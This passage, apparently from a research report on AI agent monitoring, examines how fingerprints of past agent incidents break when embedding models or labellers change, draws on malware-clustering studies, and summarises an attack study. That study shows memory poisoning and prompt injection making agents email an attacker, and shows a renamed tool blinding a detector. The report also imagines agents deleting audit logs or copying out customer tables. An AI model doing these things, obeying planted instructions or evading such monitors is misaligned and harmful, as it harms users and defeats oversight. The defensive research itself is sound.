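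The faults were also a poor test of order. The F1 scores come from trajectories that GPT-5 had spoiled by inserting one to three wrong steps into good ones. In one published example, two of the original steps have also swapped places, but the trajectory has two new steps that don't belong to the task. The set of actions alone would reveal those additions. A better test would shuffle the steps of each trajectory and measure how far the score falls.

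The model's F1 also fell from 0.96 on trajectories of two to five steps to 0.87 on those with more than ten. Advani attributes the drop to compressing every sequence into 128 numbers, whatever its length. Coding agents and the agents in Toolathlon often take 20 steps or more.

In the repair experiment by Zhao and colleagues, accuracy fell from 96% to 77% when the order of the actions was removed. This is a cleaner comparison because the repairs were the same both times. Malware researchers have also had good results with triples of system calls without their arguments. Both findings concern recognising a model or a program family, so we can only infer that order would help as much in recognising misconduct.

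A monitor could store the set of actions, the links and the full sequence for each known incident, and search by the set first because reordering can't affect it. Khatchadourian notes that two runs with the same sequence always have the same set, so a search for identical sets would never miss an identical sequence. The monitor could then use the links and the sequence to decide which matches a reviewer reads first. Searching by sets would produce more collisions, so this is practical only if the set has enough detail, such as the type of object in each call, to keep the list of matches short.

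## What a new version of the embedding model does to stored fingerprints

An embedding can be compared only with embeddings from the same model, so when a monitoring team switches to a newer embedding model, its stored fingerprints of past incidents may no longer match anything. A fingerprint stored as a set of actions or a list of links keeps its meaning as long as someone keeps the definitions.

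### Why two models give one trajectory different vectors

Training determines which texts an embedding model places close together, but not which direction stands for what. If R is a rotation, then for any two vectors x and y:

(Rx) · (Ry) = x · y

Rotating all the vectors leaves every distance and angle between them unchanged. Suppose the old model places the timeout repair at (1, 0) and the theft of the customer table at (0, 1), and the new model rotates everything by 90 degrees. The repair is now at (0, 1) and the theft at (−1, 0). The two runs are as far apart as before, but a repair embedded with the new model exactly matches the stored fingerprint of the theft, while a theft embedded with the new model looks unrelated to it.

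With hundreds of dimensions, such a false match is very unlikely. The cosine similarity of two random vectors of 768 numbers averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√768, or 0.036. After an arbitrary rotation, the old and new vectors of one trajectory would look just as unrelated, and a threshold of 0.5 would be almost 14 standard deviations above the average. The monitor would stop finding repeats, without a flood of false alarms to prompt an investigation.

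*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the vectors that different embedding models produced for the same text, using Wikipedia texts and user questions. When the models were built on different pretrained networks, the average cosine between the two vectors was between −0.03 and 0.04. Among 8,192 candidates, the matching text ranked about 4,100th on average, about what random ordering would give.

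Models built on the same pretrained network did much better, with average cosines between 0.38 and 0.68 and the right text ranked first at least 99% of the time. A monitor that looks for the nearest stored incident might still work after such an update, but one with a fixed threshold of 0.7 would miss most repeats. However, finding an identical text is easier than matching a repeated incident, which is only similar to the stored one. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) compares the top ten search results for two versions of one embedding model, BGE, and concludes that even versions of the same model are incompatible in practice.

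A real update also changes the distances, since otherwise the new model would be no better than the old one. *When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the search results of 12 pairs of different models on a million English passages. Between 11% and 29% of the new model's top ten results were not among the old model's top fifty. So even a team that undid the rotation perfectly would have to set its thresholds again.

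### What a small turn does to a short code

A monitor with millions of trajectories may shorten each embedding to a few bytes with a random-hyperplane hash, or SimHash, the method behind Liu, Wu and Li's fingerprints of agent skills. Each bit records on which side of a random plane the vector lies. Two vectors at an angle θ differ on any one bit with probability θ/π, so a code of b bits changes by bθ/π bits on average, and:

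P(code unchanged) = (1 − θ/π)^b

If an update turns a vector by 10 degrees, the cosine between old and new is 0.985, which would affect few thresholds on the full vector. But a 64-bit code changes by 3.6 bits on average and stays identical in only (17/18)^64, or 2.6%, of cases. A lookup that needs the exact code would therefore miss nearly every fingerprint in the library.

Measured updates are much larger than 10 degrees. *IVF-TQ* (2026) reports average cosines for the same passages under a mild model change (between two sizes of MiniLM) and a harsher one (from MiniLM to BGE). The last column below is calculated from the cosines.

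| Change of model | Cosine, old to new | Angle | Bits changed out of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed small turn | 0.985 | 10° | 3.6 |
| Most similar models in Jha and colleagues | 0.68 | 47° | 17 |
| Small to larger MiniLM | 0.51 | 59° | 21 |
| MiniLM to BGE | 0.24 | 76° | 27 |
| Unrelated directions | 0 | 90° | 32 |

Unrelated agent skills had an average cosine of 0.54, which corresponds to about 20 changed bits. After a switch from one MiniLM model to the other, a text's new fingerprint therefore differs from its stored one about as much as the fingerprints of two unrelated skills differ from each other.

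A monitor can handle small turns with little extra computation by splitting the code into four 16-bit pieces and accepting a match on any piece, similar to the repeated rounds of hashing in malware clustering. This finds 87% of the vectors that turned by 10 degrees, but under 1% at 59 degrees. The random planes are also part of the fingerprint, because drawing new ones makes all the old codes useless.

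### Training the new model to stay compatible

The clearest measurement of the damage comes from face recognition. In *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020) trained an old model on half of a set of celebrity photographs and a new one on the full set. They then searched stored faces and counted correct identifications at a false positive rate of 1%.

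| Model for the search image | Model for the stored images | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 59.3% |
| New, trained independently | Old | 0.0% |
| New, penalised for distance from the old vectors | Old | 0.5% |
| New, backward-compatible | Old | 67.2% to 70.7% |
| New, trained independently | New | 76.9% |

In backward-compatible training, the new model has to classify the faces well with its own classifier and also with the old model's classifier, which stays frozen:

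loss = L(new classifier) + λ L(old classifier)

The penalty on distance fails, perhaps because it constrains each vector too tightly, whereas the old classifier only requires each face's vector to fall in the right region. Compatibility can also extend across more than one update. A third model, trained to be compatible only with the second, searched the first model's vectors better than the first model did.

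Even when Shen and colleagues recomputed all the stored images, the compatible models were slightly worse, with 73.6% to 74.4% correct. The method also failed when the old and new models used very different training losses. In *Forward Compatible Training for Large-Scale Embedding Retrieval Systems*, Ramanujan, Vasu and colleagues (2021) found that compatibility can considerably limit the new model's performance. They instead store extra information about each image from the start, which a later program uses to convert the old vector.

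Few monitoring teams could use backward-compatible training, because it requires control over the new embedding model's training. *Multi-modal Knowledge Preserving Adapter for Embedding Backward Compatibility* (2026) notes that this makes it unsuitable for pretrained models that stay frozen. Ramanujan's method doesn't change the new model's training, but it needs extra information produced by a separate model. The same paper says this information is often unavailable in practice. If a team never stored it, the closest substitute is the raw log.

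### Learning a mapping afterwards

A team can also leave both models alone and learn to translate between them. The simplest translation is the rotation that best undoes the change. Given a sample of texts with old vectors A and new vectors B, a program finds the rotation R that minimises:

‖A − RB‖²

This problem has an exact solution that takes seconds to compute. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) tested it on collections of a million items, training on 20,000 pairs of old and new vectors. The scores below are recall (the share of the right items that appear in the top ten results) relative to a collection recomputed with the new model.

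| Material | No mapping | Rotation | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts, three collections | 0.59 to 0.72 | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.98 to 0.99 |
| Images | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Texts, from a much older kind of model | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.72 |

The first column is hard to explain. In the three text collections, the old model produces vectors of 384 numbers and the new one produces vectors of 768, so they can't be compared directly. Padding or randomly projecting one of them should give a score near zero.

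Zhao and Zhang's team got much worse results when they tried the same kinds of mapping on 15 pairs of different models. A rotation recovered between 6% and 98% of the new model's recall, with a median of 60%. They point out that a mapping should be compared with the old model, since a team could keep using it. In one typical pair, the old model found 83% of the relevant passages, the new one found 88%, and the new one with a rotation found only 41%. A mapping beat the old model in just one pair, by less than half a percentage point.

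Vejendla tested mappings by searching for documents that resemble a given document, while the later study mostly searched for passages that answer a question. Matching one trajectory with another is closer to Vejendla's task. Still, the later study covers many more models, and its mappings fell short even when the training data included questions, so it would be unwise to assume that a mapping for trajectories would recover 95%.

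The mapping will probably also work worst on incidents. Vejendla found that many of the remaining errors involved names that were rare in the training sample. A mapping learned from a company's ordinary trajectories would similarly fit routine work better than a stored incident such as a theft of credentials. This is an inference, since Vejendla's result comes from news articles, but a team could check it by mapping a few known incidents.

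Jha and colleagues learned translations without any paired vectors, by training a network to match the overall shapes of two collections. On held-out texts like those in training, the right vector was the closest match for 82% to 100% of translations. On medical records, this accuracy was as low as 1% for some pairs of models. For one such pair, accuracy fell from 84% to 1%, but the average cosine between the translated and true vectors fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. A high average similarity after mapping therefore doesn't prove that the mapping works.

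The researchers also recovered some information about up to 80% of a sample of 50 company emails from translated vectors alone. A team that deletes its logs for privacy but keeps the embeddings may therefore still expose some of what the logs contained.

*mini-vec2vec* (2025) describes another approach, relative representations, which avoids coordinates by replacing a text's vector with its similarities to a fixed set of reference texts. If distances between texts are similar in two models, these similarities should be roughly the same in both. A monitor could calculate them for old fingerprints from stored vectors alone, but it would need the logs of the reference trajectories to embed them with the new model. Nearest neighbours differ between models, so the match would probably be only approximate.

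### When the provider withdraws the old model

Teams that rent an embedding model can't always choose when to change it. OpenAI told users of its first embedding models to move to a newer one by January 4, 2024. Choi (2025) announced in *Gemini Embedding now generally available in the Gemini API* that Google's gemini-embedding-001 had become generally available in July 2025. Drupal's *Older Embedding models will be discontinued on Oct 30, 2025* quotes a notice that gave developers until October 30, about three and a half months later, to switch from the older models. Google Cloud gives one of those models, text-embedding-004, a later retirement date of April 1, 2027 on Google's other service.

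In 2026 OpenAI also announced the end of text-embedding-3-small, then told customers that this had been a mistake. In *Open Sourcing text-embedding-3-small after deprecation*, a thread on the company's forum, users describe how much their products depend on the model.

Once an embedding model is gone, nobody can embed new trajectories with it, so the old vectors can be compared only with one another. Vejendla warns that a team can't then train a mapping between the old and new vectors. That seems too pessimistic if the team has kept some logs, because it can embed those logs with the new model and pair the results with the stored vectors. The mapping would then be useful for fingerprints whose logs no longer exist.

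### Vocabularies and labellers have versions too

An embedding model isn't the only learned part of a fingerprint. Oderinwale's action vocabulary merges whichever neighbouring actions occur together most often, so it depends on the trajectories used to build it. Suppose the old vocabulary merges "edit the configuration" with "run tests". In a newer collection, agents more often run tests and then post a summary, so the program merges those two instead. The same timeout repair becomes:

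- **Old vocabulary:** directory, ticket, log, configuration, query, edit + tests, summary
- **New vocabulary:** directory, ticket, log, configuration, query, edit, tests + summary

The two versions share five of nine distinct symbols, so J = 0.56, even though no action has changed. If the monitor stored the sequence, a program can convert it by expanding the merged symbols and applying the new vocabulary. If it stored only how often each symbol occurred, as in Oderinwale's signatures, the order is lost and conversion may be impossible.

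Language models that label or summarise steps are harder to replace. Most of the embedding models Jha and colleagues used accept at most 512 tokens, so a program has to cut up or summarise a long trajectory before embedding it. Clio and Hodoscope both embed summaries written by a language model, so changing either the language model or the embedding model can change the fingerprint.

Oderinwale provides a measure of how far such labels can differ. Four language models compared coding agents' plans with the real fix and classified the first mistake, for example as a wrong file or as a wrong operation in the right place. Cohen's kappa measures how often two judges agree beyond chance:

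κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

Kappa is (p − e)/(1 − e), where p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance. For judges from different model families, kappa was below 0.05. If chance alone produced 40% agreement, these judges would have agreed less than 43% of the time.

Each judge's average kappa with the others was between 0.12 and 0.16, so judges from the same family must have agreed more than judges from different families. If the averages weight each partner equally, the two GPT models had a kappa of at least 0.37. Upgrading within a family is probably safer than switching to another one, but 0.37 is too low to treat the labels as interchangeable. These models date from 2024, and the task required fine judgment, so judges would presumably agree far more on whether a step reads a file.

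Many vector databases also have a learned part, a codebook of typical patterns in the data that they use to compress vectors. *IVF-TQ* tests databases that learn their codebook from one model's vectors and then receive another's. Recall was 72% after a mild change of model and 52% after a harsh one. A method without a learned codebook had 89% and 87% recall after the same changes.

TLSH avoids most of these problems because it has no trained parts, and the same bytes always give the same digest under the same settings. Its developers added "T1" to the start of each digest to identify the version. The software still reads older digests without it, and a collection can contain both kinds. The few exceptions include builds that produce longer digests and a fast mode that leaves out the checksum.

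However, the mark covers only the hashing. If a monitor starts writing "open file" instead of "read file", the digests change but the mark stays the same. A fingerprint record should therefore include the version of every step, including the list of actions and any labelling model with its prompt. For embeddings, Zhao and Zhang's team fixed the prompt, the way the model combines its outputs into one vector, and the exact revision of the model, among other settings.

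### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep using the old model | Running it for as long as the library is in use | A provider can withdraw it |
| Keep the logs and recompute | Storage and embedding fees | Thresholds need setting again |
| Learn a mapping | A sample of texts with old and new vectors | Unknown losses, perhaps worst on rare incidents |
| Recheck a reference set | Embedding a small sample after each change | Finds the damage without repairing it |

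The simplest remedy is to keep using the same version, if the team has its own copy of the model. The team would miss later improvements, but a fingerprint library benefits more from consistency than most search engines do.

For a library of known incidents, recomputing the fingerprints is so cheap that a mapping hardly seems worth the risk. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* gives prices of $0.02 and $0.13 per million tokens for two OpenAI embedding models. At those prices, recomputing a library of 1,000 incidents of 100,000 tokens each would cost between $2 and $13. Recomputing all 481 million transcripts that Anthropic filtered, at an assumed 10,000 tokens each, would cost roughly $96,000 to $625,000. A team would need to recompute its whole archive only to search it for a newly discovered kind of misconduct.

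Large archives can be re-embedded gradually. In one method that Zhao and Zhang's team tested, each search uses the old vectors to find 50 candidates, and the new model embeds and ranks only those. For their typical pair of models, recall came within 0.0023 of the new model's after about 26% of the passages had been re-embedded. The old model has to remain available to embed each search. Retiring it still requires re-embedding every document, so this method and the mappings only postpone that work.

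Rechecking a reference set is worthwhile whichever repair a team chooses, because a failed update produces no alarms. Embedding the same text every day would reveal most unannounced changes, since the cosine similarity between the new vector and the stored one should stay at almost exactly 1. To test for lost matches, the team needs pairs of runs known to belong together. If 59 such pairs all still match after an update, the team can be 95% confident that it has lost fewer than 5% of matches of that kind.

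The set also needs many unrelated trajectories. When Zhao and Zhang's team used part of their collection to estimate the difference in quality between two models, they underestimated it in 100 of 108 samples. This happened because a smaller collection contains fewer wrong passages that could outrank the right one. Similarly, a new threshold could look safe when tested against a few dozen harmless runs, yet produce thousands of false matches across a company's real traffic.

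## How far behavioural families extend to new cases

A monitoring team can keep every version of its fingerprinting software and still lose matches, because the behaviour it monitors changes. Suppose the team has stored ten credential thefts as one behavioural family. The next theft may be another member of that family, with the same model and tools. It may instead happen in a new environment, such as a different scaffold, or a year later, when agents have different habits. The next incident may also belong to a family that nobody has stored.

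Malware tests often measure little besides how well a fingerprint works on new family members, and a good score on that doesn't show that the fingerprint will still work under the other changes. All the samples in Bayer's accuracy test, for instance, arrived between October 2007 and January 2008 and ran in the same sandbox.

### Bayer's method on a second collection

In *On Challenges in Evaluating Malware Clustering* (2010), Li, Liu and colleagues suspected that Bayer's 2,658 samples had simply been easy to sort, since antivirus products had agreed on their families. To check, they clustered the same samples using three plagiarism detectors, which look for copied software and were not designed to handle the disguises that malware uses. One detector compares whole sequences of Windows function calls, and the other two compare sets of triples of calls. None of them uses the calls' arguments.

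| Method | F-measure, Bayer's samples | F-measure, second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Bayer's behavioural profiles | 0.956 | 0.630 |
| Triples of system calls | 0.960 | not tested |
| Triples of Windows function calls | 0.952 | 0.613 |
| Sequences of Windows function calls | 0.943 | 0.609 |

On Bayer's samples, the plagiarism detectors did about as well as his method. The comparison favoured them somewhat, because Li and colleagues stopped the clustering where the cluster sizes best matched those from Bayer's method. Still, these samples could evidently be clustered well without features designed for malware. The score of 0.960 for system calls also supports the view that Bayer's raw logs did badly because of the system-call arguments they contained.

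For the second collection, Li's team drew 5,121 samples from VX Heavens, an online malware archive. Two sandboxes produced usable records for 3,841 of them, and four antivirus products agreed on the family for 1,114. Bayer's team ran the samples and calculated the distances between them. With the original threshold, the F-measure was only 0.630, and none of the other thresholds Li's team tried raised it.

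This result counts against the original suspicion, because none of the methods sorted these samples well even though antivirus products had agreed on them too. Li and colleagues leave the question open.

### Why two large families make a test easier

Family size is part of the explanation. Two variants of the Allaple worm dominated Bayer's samples, and the larger one alone made up 48.5% of them. The largest family in the second collection made up 14%.

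Li and colleagues illustrate the effect with eight samples. Suppose seven belong to one family and one to another, and a program divides them into groups of seven and one. Even if it isolates the wrong sample, its precision and recall are both 7/8. Now suppose the samples form two families of four, and the program makes two groups of four. In 36 of the 70 possible divisions, each group gets two members of each family, and precision and recall are both 4/8. Random guessing would average 0.89 in the first case and 0.63 in the second.

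By the same calculation, a program that put every sample into a single cluster would have an F-measure of 0.65 on Bayer's samples and 0.25 on the second collection. The fall from 0.956 to 0.630 therefore exaggerates how much worse Bayer's method did on the second collection.

Li's team then randomly removed members of Bayer's two largest families until each had 200, and clustered the remaining samples again. The F-measure fell from 0.956 to 0.815, averaged over ten trials. The change in proportions can't explain the whole drop. Even if every original error had fallen outside the two large families, the same errors among the roughly 1,050 remaining samples would give an F-measure of about 0.89. The removal must also have caused new errors, perhaps because some families lost the members that had connected the rest.

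A library of agent incidents would start with few incidents per family. If it lacks the intermediate cases that link a family's members, accuracy figures from large malware families will overstate its accuracy, though this is an inference.

Family size doesn't explain the whole difference, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. No family made up more than about 19% of the reduced version of Bayer's set, but it still scored 0.815, far above 0.630. The malware in the second collection also behaved less uniformly. In the same sandbox, record length varied within a family by about 7% for Bayer's samples and by 130% for those in the second collection. About 90% of Bayer's samples tried to connect to a network, compared with 35% in the second collection.

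Li's team call their conclusions tentative, partly because the plagiarism detectors used records from a different sandbox in the second test. The change of sandbox probably mattered little, since the detectors still scored 0.933 and 0.946 on Bayer's samples when these were run in the new one. They also warn against treating plagiarism detectors as equal to Bayer's method, which is much faster on large collections and should be harder for malware authors to evade.

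### Later samples of malware

*MutantX-S*, by Hu, Shin and colleagues, measured how quickly a stored set of families goes out of date. Their program compares short sequences of machine instructions in each file's code, not the file's behaviour. It clusters old samples, names each cluster after its most common family, and gives every new sample the name of the nearest cluster.

The test used more than 40,000 samples from a single year, dated by a field that the compiler writes into each file. When the program had only samples from January to June for reference, it labelled about 70% of July's samples correctly but under 40% of December's. When the researchers kept adding the latest months, accuracy stayed between 70% and 80%. Using only the most recent six months lowered accuracy by 2 or 3 percentage points, so a team may not need to keep all its older samples.

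New families probably caused some of the decline. The program always assigns a name already on its list, so it can't correctly label a family that first appeared in the autumn. Hu and colleagues don't separate these errors from errors on new variants of old families.

Singh, Walenstein and Lakhotia (2012), in *Tracking Concept Drift in Malware Families*, looked only at known families and found almost no change over time. They used over 3,500 samples from three families, spanning more than five years, and compared pairs of machine instructions after removing any packing, the outer layer that hides a program. The variants' similarity to an early one stayed about the same over time, and retraining a classifier barely changed its accuracy. Apparently the malware writers kept changing the packing, while the malicious code underneath stayed much the same.

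Singh's team warn that three families don't represent malware in general. Hu's team also unpacked their samples, so changes in packing can't fully explain the decline they found. The two results are compatible if individual families stay recognisable for years while a fixed set of families covers a shrinking share of new malware.

Both studies concern code, so applying them to agents is an inference. Singh and colleagues distinguish changes made by a malware author from changes caused by a new compiler or library, which alter the file but not its purpose. A new model or scaffold could similarly alter an agent's trajectory but not its purpose. Singh and colleagues expect compiler updates to be months or years apart, but a company may change its agents' software much more often, so stored trajectories could become outdated sooner than stored malware.

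### Families that were absent from training

Dambra, Han and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test on unknown families in *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*. They trained classifiers to tell malware from harmless programs, using 670 malware families with 100 samples each, and then tested them on malware from about 1,500 other families. The classifiers only had to recognise a sample as malicious, not to name its family.

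| Features | Malware caught, known families | Malware caught, unseen families |
|---|---|---|
| File contents | 95.7% | 81.5% |
| Behaviour in a sandbox | 89.2% | 89.8% |
| Both | 93.4% | 90.8% |

The classifier that used file contents did better on known malware families, but the one that used behaviour lost no accuracy on unseen families. This is some of the best evidence for behavioural monitoring. However, on another set of malware, to which antivirus products had given no family name, the behavioural classifier caught only 80.5%, while the one using file contents caught 94.3%. The behavioural classifier also did poorly on unseen families when it had trained on only a few, and overtook the other as the number of training families grew. An agent monitor with only a handful of known incidents to train on would be in a similar position to the classifier trained on few families.

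Dambra and colleagues also found that, in the classifier that used only behaviour, Windows registry operations accounted for 25% of the total feature contribution when the task was to tell malware from harmless software, but only 0.6% when it was to name the family. Many families use the same registry entries to start with Windows or to switch off security features, and harmless programs have little reason to touch them. A fingerprint designed to separate families would give such operations almost no weight, even though they could reveal a family nobody has seen.

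A classifier can't correctly name a family that was absent from training, but it may be less certain about it. If it gives family k the probability pₖ, and there are C families, the uncertainty is:

U = −Σ pₖ log pₖ / log C

The uncertainty score U is 0 when the classifier assigns all the probability to one family and 1 when it assigns equal probability to every family. With 670 families, an even split between two gives 0.11. The scores were clearly higher for unseen families than for known ones. A monitor could therefore send uncertain cases to a reviewer, but Dambra's team didn't set a threshold or measure false alarms. Identifying agents' models has also been much less reliable in open-set tests, which include models absent from the training data, than in closed-set tests.

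### What a family of agent misconduct could be

Agent incidents could belong together because they have the same cause, the same method or the same effect. These definitions can disagree completely, as three imagined incidents show:

| Incident | Cause | Method | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Instruction planted in a ticket | Shell command | Audit log deleted |
| B | Instruction planted in a ticket | Database query | Customer table copied out |
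| C | Agent's own shortcut | Shell command | Customer table copied out |

Grouping by cause puts A with B, grouping by method puts A with C, and grouping by effect puts B with C, so three reviewers using different definitions would not agree on any pair.

Malware analysts can settle many such disputes by looking for shared code, but Singh and colleagues still call the term "malware family" fuzzy because two analysts may place the same sample in different families. Labels also change. When Dambra's team looked up their 239,417 collected samples again after 54 days, 9.7% had a different family name.

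Shared code doesn't help sort agents' trajectories into families, because all of a company's agents may run on the same model and scaffold, and nearly all of their trajectories are harmless. A reviewer has to work from the record, and the cause is often the hardest part to establish. To find out whether the ticket caused incident B, someone might have to rerun the task several times without the planted instruction. Using language models as reviewers doesn't easily solve this, because judges from different model families agreed little when they classified coding agents' mistakes.

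The best definition of a behavioural family depends on what the team wants to do. A team needs to group incidents by cause to prevent a repeat, and by effect to assess the damage. A fingerprint of tool calls mainly captures the method. It would be sensible to record the cause, effect and method of each incident and measure a fingerprint's accuracy on each separately, since it could do well on one and fail on the others.

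### Faults made to order

Researchers can avoid arguments over labels by creating the faults themselves. Liu and colleagues did this in TrajAD, though with ordinary task errors, not misconduct. They took 31,742 sound trajectories from 13 tasks, introduced a fault into each, and had a language model continue from there, which gave them 63,484 trajectories including the originals. Human reviewers checked 500 and agreed with the labelled fault type in 96.2% of them.

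A small language model trained on this material detected faults with an F1 of 81.8%, compared with 70.4% without the training. When the training left out every task in which an agent acts in a simulated physical environment, F1 on those tasks was 83.1%, almost the same as the 83.8% with them included. However, the share of cases in which the model correctly identified where the fault began fell from 52.5% to 38.3%.

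This is encouraging evidence about new tasks, although Advani's Trajectory Guard transferred poorly between trajectory formats. TrajAD used the same types of fault, produced by the same procedure, in training and testing, so its detector may partly have learned to recognise how the generating model writes. Liu and colleagues report no test on a type of fault, agent model or scaffold that was left out of training. Their categories would also miss a lot of misconduct, since an agent could repair the timeout and steal the customer table without failing its task or wasting steps on it.

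### Two causes with the same effect

*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) studied actual attacks on agents in a staged setting. In memory poisoning, an attacker hides a rule in a document, for example that all reports must go to a certain address. The agent saves the rule in long-term memory and follows it in a later session. In prompt injection, as Leong uses the term, the rule is in the current request. Both attacks end with an email to the attacker, so they have the same effect but different causes.

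An earlier version of the paper, known as *Forensic Trajectory Signatures*, held that a log of tool calls was enough to identify memory poisoning. The argument was that if the attacker's address exists only in the agent's memory, the agent has to retrieve it before sending the email. This part of the argument is well supported. In tests with four models, the agent retrieved something from memory before sending the email in all 289 successful attacks.

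However, other sessions contain the same sequence. In a small test of prompt injection, 7 of 20 agents also recalled something before sending, though the raw logs of this test are missing from the published data. The sequence is also normal in harmless work, such as looking up a deadline and emailing it to colleagues. Leong has therefore withdrawn the claim that the sequence identifies memory poisoning.

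The absence of a recall from the log doesn't rule out memory poisoning either, because some scaffolds put stored memories straight into the agent's prompt without a tool call. A poisoned memory can then lead to an email with no recall in the log, just as a prompt injection can. When the log does contain a recall before an email, the order of the calls doesn't show whether the email used what the agent recalled.

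Leong trained a classifier on 2,520 staged runs by nine open-weight models. The attack succeeded in 1,919 runs and failed in 601. The classifier's 19 features record only the number and order of tool calls. In the first two rows below, a score of 1 means every successful attack ranked above every failed one, and 0.5 is chance.

| What was new in the test | Result |
|---|---|
| One of the nine models | 1.00 for six models, lower for three |
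| One of seven defence settings | 1.00 for five, 0.71 and 0.44 for the others |
| Another scaffold, with newer models | Flagged 186 of 188 successful attacks |
| A memory tool with another name | Flagged 0 of 51, or 46 of 51 after translating the name |
| Sharing a document instead of sending an email | Flagged 0 of 37, or 37 of 37 after translating the name |
| Harmless work with a recall before an email | Flagged every session |

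The classifier worked well on most new models and on a new scaffold, a much better result than the attribution studies got when they changed scaffolds. But a new tool name made the classifier useless until someone supplied a translation. The score of 0.44 came from a defence that removes the recall tool, so the usual sequence could no longer appear.

Leong also found that the 2,520 runs contained only 22 different combinations of the 19 features. A table of the usual outcome for each combination did as well as the trained classifier. When Leong left each combination out of training in turn, accuracy fell to 76.2%, the same as calling every run a successful attack. The classifier had learned a short list of patterns and was not useful for any others. It worked on new models because the attack forced them into the same few patterns.

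This suggests building fingerprints for new cases from steps that the misconduct can't do without instead. Such steps should carry over to other models and scaffolds better than habits do, but they are useful only if ordinary work seldom includes them. In 4,160 harmless sessions with 13 models, Leong's classifier flagged 25% when recalling a fact was optional and 58% when the instructions required it. Even at the lower rate, if 1% of sessions were attacks, only about one alert in 26 would be correct. In another test, combining the classifier with a check for whether the email went outside the company still flagged 58 of 129 legitimate emails to clients and other outsiders.

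### How many new cases a test needs

Repeated runs can make a test of new cases look larger than it is. In one experiment, Leong planted the same kind of poisoned example in the memory of agents doing six kinds of task, and the scaffold delivered it every time. GPT-4.1 followed the example in all 60 runs when writing up meetings but in none of 60 when writing compliance reports. Runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike, so 60 of them may provide little more information than one.

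Leong therefore counts distinct scenarios instead of runs. If a pattern holds in all n scenarios of a test, the upper end of a 95% interval for the share of exceptions is:

p = z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96

At least 35 scenarios are needed to bring this below 10%. The 289 successful attacks came from 87 scenarios spread over several experiments, and the largest single test had 33. The scenarios also have to differ in substance. One of Leong's designs listed 36, but a setting that was supposed to vary the poisoned example had no effect on it, so only 12 were distinct.

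By the same calculation, a fingerprint that recognised all four of Anthropic's incidents could still miss up to 49% of new ones. Rerunning those four incidents more times would not lower that figure.
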